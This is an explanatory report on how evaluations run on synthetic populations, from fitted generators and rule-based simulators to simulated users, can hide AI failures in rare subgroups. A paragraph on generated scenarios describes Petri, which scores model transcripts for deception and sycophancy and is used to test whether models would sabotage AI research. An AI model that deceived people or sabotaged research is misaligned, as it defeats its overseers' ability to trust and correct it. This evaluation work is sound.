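# Whether evaluations run on synthetic populations miss failures in rare subgroups

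## What a synthetic population is and how a test on one can miss a failure

A synthetic population is a set of generated records, people or scenarios that developers use in place of real ones to test an AI system. A company may run a risk calculator on a million invented patients, or use a language model to simulate a few thousand customers who want refunds. The generator is the statistical model, rule-based simulator or language model that produces the population. The source data are the real data, if any, used to fit the generator. Makers of medical software, shopping assistants, self-driving cars and large language models test this way.

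One reason to test on simulated users is privacy. In *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, a 2026 talk, Yu explained that a mortgage lender cannot share applicants' documents even with its own production teams. (Yu is a computer scientist at Columbia University who also founded a company that builds simulated customers, so has a stake in the practice.) Another reason is cost. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) put the price of one simulated conversation at $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the customer. The usual alternative, according to Yu, is to ask colleagues to chat with the agent, collect the errors, fix them, and then ask the same colleagues again. This is slow, and colleagues who build software tend to ask questions that reflect their background. New products also have few real conversations to learn from, a gap that Zhang, Ling and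 colleagues try to fill with simulated users in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*.

Testers also use synthetic data to get cases that are rare in real data. Waymo (2026) generates driving scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a raging fire, which its cars could hardly record on the road in useful numbers. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) lists edge cases and missing subgroups among the legitimate reasons for using synthetic data. It was written for an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think-tank. Testers therefore often use a generator because a group is small, but they also have the least real data for checking the generator's output when the group is small.

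### Four kinds of synthetic population

The most direct kind of synthetic population consists of records sampled from a model fitted to real data. The model, called a generator, estimates how variables such as age, blood pressure, smoking and diagnosis are related in the source data, then draws new records from that estimate. The MHRA made a cardiovascular dataset this way from anonymised records of British general practices, and its *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* offers the dataset to companies for validating medical AI. The dataset holds 499,344 synthetic people, according to HDR UK's entry in a national catalogue of health data, *CPRD Cardiovascular Disease Synthetic Dataset*. Fitted generators are known to be weak in the tail, the low-probability part of a distribution where unusual cases lie. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a generator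 keeps producing common cases and drops uncommon ones.

Rule-based simulators work without patient records. The best-known is Synthea, an open-source program. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, it takes a region's demographics from the US census, creates individuals to match, and simulates each one from birth to death or to the present day. Each individual passes through disease modules, which are flowcharts with probabilities attached. In a simplified module for ear infection, a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infection leads to a doctor's visit, where the child has some chance of getting an antibiotic and some chance of getting a painkiller. A 2026 synthetic population of Rhode Island from Brown University uses more than 80 modules. Programmers build the modules from published statistics and care guidelines, so a rare complication exists in such a population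 only if someone wrote it into a module.

A simulated user is a language model playing a person who talks to the system under test. It follows a persona, a description that may cover age, dialect, illness, mood or goal. One persona in τ-bench is Mei Davis, a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is described as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent being tested can look up and change orders. It passes if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information, which here is two dollar amounts.

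In generated scenarios, a model invents the whole situation. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025 and has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, an "auditor" model simulates the setting for the model under test, including users and tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios for the auditor to start from. Much of this is red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Researchers generate scenarios because hand-made evaluations take a long time to develop and then become less useful as they leak into training data or models become too capable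 for them, and privacy is hardly a factor.

### Hidden stratification

A rare subgroup is a group that makes up a small share of the deployed system's users or cases, whether or not anyone has labelled it. The definition includes unlabelled groups because of results from tests on real data.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist then reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the test images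 for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them, than on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. Cases without a drain were not rare, making up a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, but the overall AUC still hid the model's poorer performance on them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that performance differs between unrecognised subsets of the data. Breaking results down by age, sex or hospital does not solve the problem, because the failing group may not match any recorded attribute. In medical imaging, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still focuses on this mismatch between failures and available metadata. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem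 for differences in the image signal that clinical logs do not record.

A synthetic test can make such failures harder to find. The chest-drain group had no label, but its members were in the test set, so a radiologist could find the model's errors on them. If a generator leaves out an unlabelled group, reviewing the test errors cannot reveal the failure. A tester also cannot use the generator to produce more examples of a group that no one has identified.

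### The overall failure rate as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic separates the ways in which this goes wrong. Divide the population into groups. Let $w_g$ be the share of group $g$ and $r_g$ the rate at which the system fails for its members. The overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_g w_g \, r_g$$

This is the aggregate score, one result averaged over everyone. A synthetic test has its own shares $w'_g$ and its own failure rates $r'_g$, and its aggregate differs from the true one by

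$$R' - R = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\, r_g \;+\; \sum_g w'_g\,(r'_g - r_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the coverage error, which arises when a group is missing from the synthetic population or present in the wrong proportion. The right-hand sum is the error in conditional fidelity, or how closely the synthetic members of a group resemble its real members. The equation leaves out a third error, in reporting. Even if the synthetic population is perfect and contains every failure, the tester may publish only $R'$.

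Suppose a group makes up 1% of users, and the system fails for 30% of that group and 2% of everyone else. The true overall failure rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.28%.

| Test population | Group's share | Group's failure rate | Everyone else's failure rate | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.28% |
| Group's share halved | 0.5% | 30% | 2% | 2.14% |
| Members behave like the majority | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2.00% |
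| Share doubled, failure rate too low | 2% | 16% | 2% | 2.28% |

Halving the group's size moves the aggregate by 0.14 percentage points, which is within the noise of a test with 10,000 cases. Removing everything distinctive about its members moves it by 0.28 points. Nobody would hold back a product over either difference, though in a population of a million the system would be failing 3,000 members of this group. In the last row the two errors cancel, so the aggregate is exactly right even though the group's failure rate is off by almost half. Matching the real average therefore doesn't show that a synthetic test is accurate for small groups.

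One of these errors is also easier for a tester to repair than the other. If the group is too small but its members are realistic, reporting its result separately recovers the 30% failure rate, though with more noise. If its members behave like the majority, a separate report makes matters worse, because it shows a 2% failure rate for the group and gives the developer what looks like proof that the group is safe.

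A hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested shows the same effect in real data. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By those figures, subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about three in ten of the misses. If a generator had produced no subtle fractures, the detector would have scored 98.6%.

Conditional fidelity is the harder property to judge by looking at the data, because a generator can produce any number of members for a group. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, give the example of 1,000 synthetic patient records made from ten Native American people. All the variety in those records comes from the ten people. Koul and colleagues are mainly worried about training data, but a test set made this way would have the same defect. Simulated users risk being caricatures. When an audience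 member asked how to avoid this, Yu recommended matching the simulation to real conversations where a company has them, and otherwise interviewing experts, having them review the simulation, and correcting it after launch. That seems reasonable for most customers, but real conversations with a rare subgroup may stay scarce long after launch.

Whether a flaw in a synthetic population is one of coverage or conditional fidelity depends on how one defines the groups. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts residents, generated by Synthea, with published figures for the real state. The age and sex distributions matched well, but none of the synthetic patients had complications after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients. This is a failure of conditional fidelity if the group is everyone who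 had the operation, and of coverage if the group is everyone who had complications. Under either definition, a test on that population could not have shown that a tool for warning of these complications misses them, because no synthetic patient had any. Synthea had 38 modules at the time and has grown since, so newer versions may produce some complications.

### What would count as evidence

A good match on demographics is therefore weak evidence that a synthetic test handles small groups properly, and so is a realistic-looking individual record. Meeting the criteria in the document by Reich and colleagues would be stronger evidence. They ask for fidelity, meaning that the dataset captures the statistical structure of real data, and for representativeness, meaning that it reflects the full diversity of the intended users. But fidelity measured over a whole dataset can be high even when 1%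 of the records are wrong, because the measure averages over all the records. Reich and colleagues also advise against giving regulators purely synthetic evidence in most cases.

Stronger evidence comes from a reference test, which is a real test set or human study large enough for its results to be treated as the truth. The tester runs the same system on both populations and compares $r'_g$ with $r_g$ for each group. A small real test isn't necessarily more accurate than a synthetic one. A real test set of 2,000 cases would contain about 20 members of the 1% group in the example, and their measured failure rate would typically be off by some 10 percentage points through chance alone. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) use this point to argue for synthetic testing in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. A generator can learn relationships from the whole dataset and apply them to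 the small group, and the bias this introduces may be smaller than the noise it removes. Whether it is smaller depends on how closely the group resembles the rest, which a tester can determine only with more real data than was used to fit the generator.

For simulated users the reference is a study in which real people do the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, and concludes that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, put a number on the mismatch. They sort tasks into six levels of difficulty and compute

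$$\text{calibration gap} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is now the share of the human conversations at that level. (Their own name for it is expected calibration error.) Because the formula takes absolute values, a simulator that is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others cannot come out looking accurate. A gap pooled over all participants could still hide a group, though, so Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age with dialect or country, and calculated it for each group separately.

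## Theory: why generators lose or distort rare cases

A generator can misrepresent a rare subgroup even when its software works as intended. The simplest reason is that the source data may include very few members of the group.

### Too few real cases

Suppose one person in 5,000 has a particular combination of illnesses. A random sample of 10,000 records will hold two such people on average, but the actual number varies, and the probability of getting none is

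$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{10000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

Another 27% of samples hold exactly one. So in about two samples out of five, a generator has at most one real member of the group to learn from. With one, it can stay close to that person's record, which makes the group's synthetic members near-copies of each other, or it can fill in details from other patients, which makes them look like the majority. Drawing more synthetic records fixes neither problem. Copying is a known problem, and in their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that generators overfit disproportionately to underrepresented subgroups.

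Generators can also distort much larger groups. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) invented populations of 40,000 people with six yes-or-no attributes, so that they knew the true distribution. When they shrank one group from half of the population to a tenth, or about 4,000 people, every generator they tested without strong privacy noise reproduced that group less accurately than the majority.

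### Lost links between attributes

More data does not help if the generator cannot represent how attributes occur together. Suppose 2% of patients have one condition, 2% have another, and 0.5% have both. A generator that gets both rates right but treats the conditions as independent will give both to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of patients. A synthetic population of 100,000 would then include 40 people with both conditions instead of 500. Checking each column separately would not reveal the error.

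Few modern generators ignore links altogether, but they all simplify them. MST, one of the methods that Andrey and colleagues tested, connects the attributes in a tree, using only as many direct links as it takes to join them all up. Take a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease. A tenth of patients take the drug, a tenth have kidney disease, and 1% fall into both categories. A complication strikes 30% of the patients in both categories and 1% of everyone else. A tree can link the drug to the complication and kidney disease to the complication, and match both of those relationships exactly. But it treats the drug and the disease as independent once it knows whether the complication occurred. Among patients with the complication, 30.2% take the drug and 30.2% have kidney disease; among the rest, both figures are 9.7%. Since 1.29% of all patients have the complication, the tree's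 complication rate for people with both risk factors is

$$\frac{0.0129 \times 0.302^2}{0.0129 \times 0.302^2 + 0.9871 \times 0.097^2} \approx 11\%$$

instead of 30%. The tree even puts nearly the right number of patients in this group, 1.05% of the population instead of 1%. Coverage is almost perfect, every pair of columns looks right, and a test of a prescribing tool on these patients would still understate the danger by nearly two-thirds.

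Andrey and colleagues found something similar in American census data from five large states, with about ten white people for every black person. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match, and averaged it over all pairs of attributes. With no privacy noise, MST's error was 7.6% for white men and 16.0% for black men. When they fitted a separate model to each group, the errors fell to 4.8% and 6.9%. Most of the gap therefore arose because the shared model was too simple and its structure suited the majority better, not because data were scarce. The dataset had nearly 490,000 records, including tens of thousands for black residents.

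Separate models weren't a reliable fix, though. Andrey and colleagues also trained income classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real records. With the shared MST model, the classifier's AUC for black men was 0.08 lower than when it was trained on real data. With separate models, it was 0.16 lower, even though those models matched the pairs of attributes much better.

### Mode collapse in adversarial generators

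Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have a weakness of their own. A GAN consists of a generator network, which produces records, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

This puts little pressure on the generator to produce rare cases. Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of real records, and the generator reproduces everything else perfectly but never produces that category. The best possible discriminator, classifying single records from an equal mix of real and synthetic ones, would be right 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The discriminator also has few chances to learn, because a training batch of 500 real records contains no example of the category about 61% of the time.

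Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, found that such imbalance is normal in tables. Of 1,048 categorical columns in their datasets, 636 had one value that filled more than 90% of the rows. Their generator, CTGAN, deals with this through conditional sampling:

1. At each training step the program picks a column at random.
2. It picks a value from that column, with probability proportional to the logarithm of the value's frequency.
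3. It tells the generator to produce a row with that value, and adds a penalty if the row has a different one.
4. The discriminator compares the result with real rows that have the value.

Picking values in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency makes rare values appear much more often during training. If one value appears in 10 of 10,000 rows and another fills the rest, the rare value makes up 0.1% of the data but gets about 20% of the picks for its column. After training, the program returns to the real frequencies, so the synthetic population needn't contain too many rare cases.

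CTGAN still has only ten real rows to learn from, however often it uses them. It also balances only one column at a time. A patient with two common diagnoses that rarely occur together has no rare value in any column, so conditional sampling does not favour that patient. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* that even conditional sampling may collapse to the majority values when the imbalance is extreme.

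Changing the type of generator doesn't remove the problem. According to Bi and colleagues, variational autoencoders, which compress records into a simpler form and reconstruct them, can blend distinct subpopulations together. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into records step by step, are not guaranteed to cover minority cases. In *Synthetic Health Data*, Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) note that the measured fidelity of HealthGAN, a common generator of health records, differs between sociodemographic groups.

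### Privacy noise

Some makers of synthetic data deliberately add noise, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person was in the source data. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical guarantee. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the procedure that fits the generator. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

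$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2) \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. Programs commonly meet this guarantee for a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. At this setting, the noise changes the count by 10 on average, whatever the size of the count. Programs often then replace negative counts with zero.

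| | Real count of 2 | Real count of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the noise | 10 | 10 |
| Noise relative to the count | 500% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the group vanishes | 41% | practically none |
| Average count after removing negatives | 6.1 | 5,000 |

The small group disappears in two runs out of five, but its average size triples, because removing negative counts limits the downward errors and leaves the upward ones. For the same reason, a combination of attributes that nobody has gets an average count of 5.

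Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three private generators on census, hospital, shopping and image data. PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to counts and removes the negative ones. It made group sizes more equal, which Ganev and colleagues attribute to that removal. PATE-GAN, a private GAN, made small groups smaller. When they cut the digit 8 to a tenth of its usual frequency in handwritten-digit data, PATE-GAN produced no 8s at all, even with the privacy noise switched off. The third generator, DP-WGAN, had mixed effects.

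Ganev and colleagues then trained classifiers on the synthetic data. Accuracy generally fell more, or varied more, for the smaller groups, whether the generator had inflated or shrunk them. The extra members that PrivBayes created were evidently less informative than real ones would have been. This is indirect evidence about testing on synthetic data, since they tested the classifiers on real data.

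Fitting each group separately also works less well under strong privacy. Andrey and colleagues did this with a more flexible generator, AIM. As they strengthened privacy by lowering $\varepsilon$ from 100 to 1, the error rose from 1.4% to 2.6% for white men and from 2.9% to 8.1% for black men.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, $T$, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

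$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, which makes the text more predictable. Suppose 5% of real respondents would answer "no" to a question and the model has learned this rate exactly. At $T = 0.7$, the share of "no" answers falls to about 1.5%, or 15 simulated respondents in 1,000 instead of 50.

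Generators underrepresent rare combinations of answers more than rare individual answers. If a persona is defined by five independent two-way choices, and takes the option that 20% of people choose each time, its true frequency is 0.032%. Sampling at $T = 0.7$ lowers the probability of each choice from 20% to 12%, which makes the persona about twelve times rarer.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, can remove a rare answer completely. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. At the temperature above, the common answer has a probability of 98.5%, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps only that answer, and the program never draws the rare one, however many respondents it simulates.

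### How preference training narrows output

Turning both settings off would solve this if the model's probabilities were right, but further training changes them. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a huge collection. They train it first to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to produce answers that people or other models prefer.

Most methods of preference training maximise the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if its advantage is tiny. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse to the objective itself and argues that the usual penalty only opposes it. With the penalty, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$,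 where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An answer that starts at 5% drops to 0.7% if it scores $2\beta$ lower than its rival, and to 0.04% if it scores $5\beta$ lower. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows in theory that a minority preference can fall to 0%.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose among five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and called it 200 times at temperature 1. It chose the 40% option every time. For some targets, the model preferred one option so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum allowed is 2. Jang and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the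 requested distribution and the choices of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, at four stages of its training. The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning.

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven newer models to choose at random between equivalent options, with reasoning switched off. They scored the answers on an index from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (perfectly even). On English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. The degree of collapse varies widely, so a tester can't assume it is the same in every simulator. None of these experiments covers the strongest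 models of late 2026.

Supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, can make a model's answers less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, for successive versions of Olmo 3. The finished reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety and the finished instruction-following version kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning version's loss happened in supervised fine-tuning, which used examples from only two other models. The instruction-following version lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. Some of the loss was desirable because it came from removing wrong answers. The variety of wording often held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell, so a batch of simulated users could look diverse to a reader and still want much the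 same things.

Fine-tuning can largely correct this narrowing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's rate by the rate for real responses. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers have too little variety. On three large surveys of real people, three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started with too much variety, and fine-tuning corrected that too.

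This is less reassuring for rare subgroups than it sounds. If 99% of people give one answer and 1% give another, two randomly chosen people agree 98.02% of the time. If a model never gives the minority answer, its responses agree 100% of the time. The ratio of the two rates is then 1.02, which looks excellent. Fine-tuning also requires real responses, and there may be few from a rare subgroup.

### Repeated training on generated data

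Much training data now comes from other models. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the tails of a distribution progressively disappear when models train on the output of earlier models, a result that Karouzos and colleagues cite. Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a rare combination appears twice in 10,000 source records, and a generator samples 10,000 new records at exactly the source frequencies. The sample will lack the combination with probability 13.5%. If each later generator samples from the previous one's output in the same way, that probability rises to 54% by the fifth generation and 71% by the tenth, because a generator of this kind can never bring back a combination that has disappeared.

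Keeping the real data in the training set prevents permanent loss. If each generation trains on the original 10,000 records and 10,000 new synthetic ones, the two real cases are always included, so the combination's share of the training data cannot fall below half its true value. If only one record in ten is real, the share can fall to a tenth of its true value. A small proportion of real data therefore keeps a group in the training data but may leave it badly undercounted.

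Broader synthetic data may also help restore a model's lost variety. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 began as a copy of the reasoning version taken after supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues report that further fine-tuning on examples from more varied sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Many of those examples came from language models. The experiment measured variety but did not test whether the restored answers match those of real minorities.

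### Shared blind spots

The mechanisms above affect only the generator. When a language model plays the user, the cases it fails to represent may also be the ones the system under test handles badly, particularly if both are built on similar models.

How much a simulated user's gaps matter depends on how many of the system's failures fall in them. Suppose the system fails on 5% of real inputs, and the simulated user never produces 10% of the inputs that real people would. If the missing inputs are unrelated to the failures, the measured failure rate is still 5%. But if the simulator and the system both learned from text in which certain dialects or situations hardly appear, the missing inputs might contain four-fifths of the failures. The remaining failures would make up 1% of real inputs, spread over the 90% that the simulator can produce, so the measured rate would be about 1.1%. If a similar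 model also judges the conversations, it may overlook some of those remaining failures.

There is some reason to expect a simulator to omit the same inputs that the tested system gets wrong. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that found very similar outputs across many model families and sizes. But different families don't always share the same quirks. When Jang and colleagues asked models for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o favoured 42, while models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Neither result measures how often a simulator's omissions match the tested system's errors, so the size of the effect is unknown. Using a simulator from a different family is a sensible precaution, but it can't help with gaps that all the families share.

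### Oversampling a rare group

Synthetic populations lose their tails by default, but nothing in this theory makes the loss inevitable. A tester can override it by asking for more of a group. CTGAN can be told which category to generate, and a developer can give half of all simulated users a persona that 1% of real users fit. Language models can also supply the probabilities and leave the sampling to ordinary software. GPT-4o could not draw from a distribution, but when Jang and colleagues asked it to write the probabilities down, it came within 0.03 of the target on average. Software can then sample at the right frequencies or at any others the tester wants.

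Oversampling solves the problem of having too few members of a rare group in a test. In the earlier example, the group makes up 1% of users and has a 30% failure rate. A test with 10,000 users in realistic proportions contains 100 members of the group, so the measured failure rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the tester includes 5,000 members instead, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the tester can still give the group its true weight of 1% when calculating the aggregate score.

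Generating more synthetic members of a rare subgroup does not improve conditional fidelity. If the system fails for 16% of the synthetic members but a larger share of the real ones, testing 5,000 synthetic members makes the wrong figure look precise, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

Yavo and colleagues propose a program that finds categories missing from the synthetic data and retrains part of the generator on real rows from each one. If a category has fewer than ten real rows, the program adds random rows from the whole dataset to reach ten. A category with three real members would thus reappear in the synthetic population, but the other seven rows used for retraining would mostly describe people outside it. Steering a generator more strongly towards a group can also reduce the variety within it. Bi and colleagues explain that stronger guidance in diffusion models produces samples that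 fit the requested description better but differ less from one another.

Better fidelity may reduce the group's privacy, since a generator that closely reproduces three real patients also reveals a lot about them. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) cites evidence that oversampling a minority class disproportionately exposes its records.

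## Comparisons of synthetic records with the real records behind them

Theory explains why generators lose or distort rare cases, but how much they do so depends on the generator and the data. Researchers who have the real records can measure this by counting the same conditions and groups in the real and synthetic datasets.

### Nearly a million people with diabetes

*High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) compares synthetic records with the real records of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. Each record gives the person's sex, age at each medical visit and diagnoses, which cover diabetes and 80 other conditions. Ortuño and colleagues generated the synthetic records with a dual adversarial autoencoder, which uses discriminators like those in a GAN to make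 both the compressed and the rebuilt records more realistic. They trained it with differential privacy, drew 800,000 synthetic patients per run, and discarded about 12% of them for faults such as having no diabetes diagnosis. They repeated this with different random seeds and training samples.

The synthetic patients did well on standard measures of fidelity. One measure, used for yes-or-no columns such as a diagnosis, equals 1 minus the gap between real and synthetic prevalence. Its median was 0.99, but a generator that omitted a disease affecting one person in 1,000 would still score 0.999 for that disease. Another measure compares the correlations between pairs of conditions. Its median was 0.97, but some pairs scored 0. These were pairs of very rare conditions, and they scored 0 mainly because the generator had reversed the direction of the correlation.

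Errors in prevalence grew substantially for conditions that affected fewer than 5% of patients. Ortuño and colleagues illustrate this with charts of hypertension, which is common, and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that the generator reproduced less well. When they left out the conditions below 5%, the correlation between real and synthetic prevalence rose only from 0.989 to 0.994, but the root mean square relative error fell from 0.653 to 0.461. This error is

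$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p'_d-p_d}{p_d}\right)^2}$$

where $p_d$ is the real prevalence of condition $d$ and $p'_d$ its synthetic prevalence. A value of 0.653 means that the errors are typically about 65% of the true prevalence, with the largest errors counting most.

A near-perfect correlation can coexist with errors of this size because rare conditions barely affect it. Take five invented conditions:

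| Condition | Real prevalence | Synthetic prevalence | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| D | 1% | 2% | +100% |
| E | 0.1% | 0% | −100% |

The correlation between the two prevalence columns is 0.9998, even though the synthetic records have twice the real prevalence of condition D and no cases of condition E. The root mean square relative error is 0.63, close to the figure for the diabetes cohort.

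Five per cent of the Andalusian cohort is about 45,000 people, so a shortage of real cases can't explain all of the errors. Ortuño and colleagues tested only one type of generator and always trained it with differential privacy, so their results don't show how much of the error came from privacy noise. The error of 0.461 for the more common conditions is also large, but a few bad cases could produce it. If 19 of 20 conditions were perfect and the other had three times its true prevalence, the error would be 0.45.

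The generator also distorted patterns in much larger groups. In the real data, women receive more diagnoses than men in early adulthood and later life, and men receive more between about 45 and 65. Some synthetic populations followed this pattern, while others shifted it to later ages or fluctuated implausibly. Among five runs on the same training data, the run that scored best on associations between diagnoses matched this pattern worst, so a tester who chose a run by that score would have chosen the least suitable one for comparing men with women.

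### Rare conditions in other datasets

Generators sometimes produce too many rare cases instead of too few. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), a model trained on health records generated 3.9 million synthetic patient histories. Common diagnoses, drugs and procedures appeared at about the right rate, but uncommon ones tended to appear too often. Generators can also reproduce uncommon conditions at close to the real rate. In *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, 4.8% of both the real and the synthetic patients with chronic hives also had atopic dermatitis. The 5% level in the diabetes cohort is therefore not a general boundary.

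Synthetic records may include a rare diagnosis at the right rate but assign it to the wrong kinds of patients. In *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, Josling, Diouf and Khanna (2026) used a language model designed for health records on three datasets, the largest of which covered 3.5 million hospital patients in Queensland, Australia. The synthetic versions kept at least 85% of the diagnosis codes, which Josling and colleagues take as a sign that the method captures even infrequent events. But before training on the Queensland data, they merged codes that occurred fewer than 50 times into broader categories. After generating the records, they replaced each broad category with a specific code drawn at random according to the real frequencies for each sex. A rare diagnosis therefore appears at roughly its true frequency, but in patients whose ages, other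 illnesses and hospital visits are typical of the broader category.

### Differences between demographic groups

Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, gave an early demonstration that fidelity differs by age, sex and race. They examined three published datasets made with HealthGAN. To check coverage, they adapted a measure from clinical trials called log disparity:

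$$\log \frac{\text{odds of belonging to group } g \text{ in the synthetic data}}{\text{odds of belonging to group } g \text{ in the real data}}$$

Bhanot and colleagues divide a group's odds in the synthetic data by its odds in the real data, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and $p$ is the group's share. A ratio of 1 means that the group has the right share. They call a group under-represented if the ratio is below 0.9, and highly under-represented if it is below 0.8. If a group makes up 8% of real patients and 6% of synthetic ones, the ratio is 0.73, so the group is highly under-represented even though its share is off by only two percentage points. They also tested whether each difference was larger than chance would produce.

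A synthetic version of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital highly under-represented Black patients and patients who died, and highly over-represented white and Asian patients. Someone using it to test a tool that predicts death in intensive care would have too few deaths to test on, and even fewer among Black patients.

A synthetic dataset on Americans' sleep had nearly the right number of people in each age group, but it reproduced the sleep of the oldest less well. Bhanot and colleagues correlated real and synthetic sleep times from day to day, then compared each group's correlation with everyone else's. By this measure, the synthetic data was much worse for people aged 75 and over than for people aged 15 to 24. This result may overstate the problem, because older people sleep about the same amount every day, so their correlation depends largely on small fluctuations. The synthetic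 data got their average sleep about right. In the third dataset, insurance claims for children with autism, the synthetic data tracked several kinds of illness over time, including seizures and sleep disorders, less well for Asian children.

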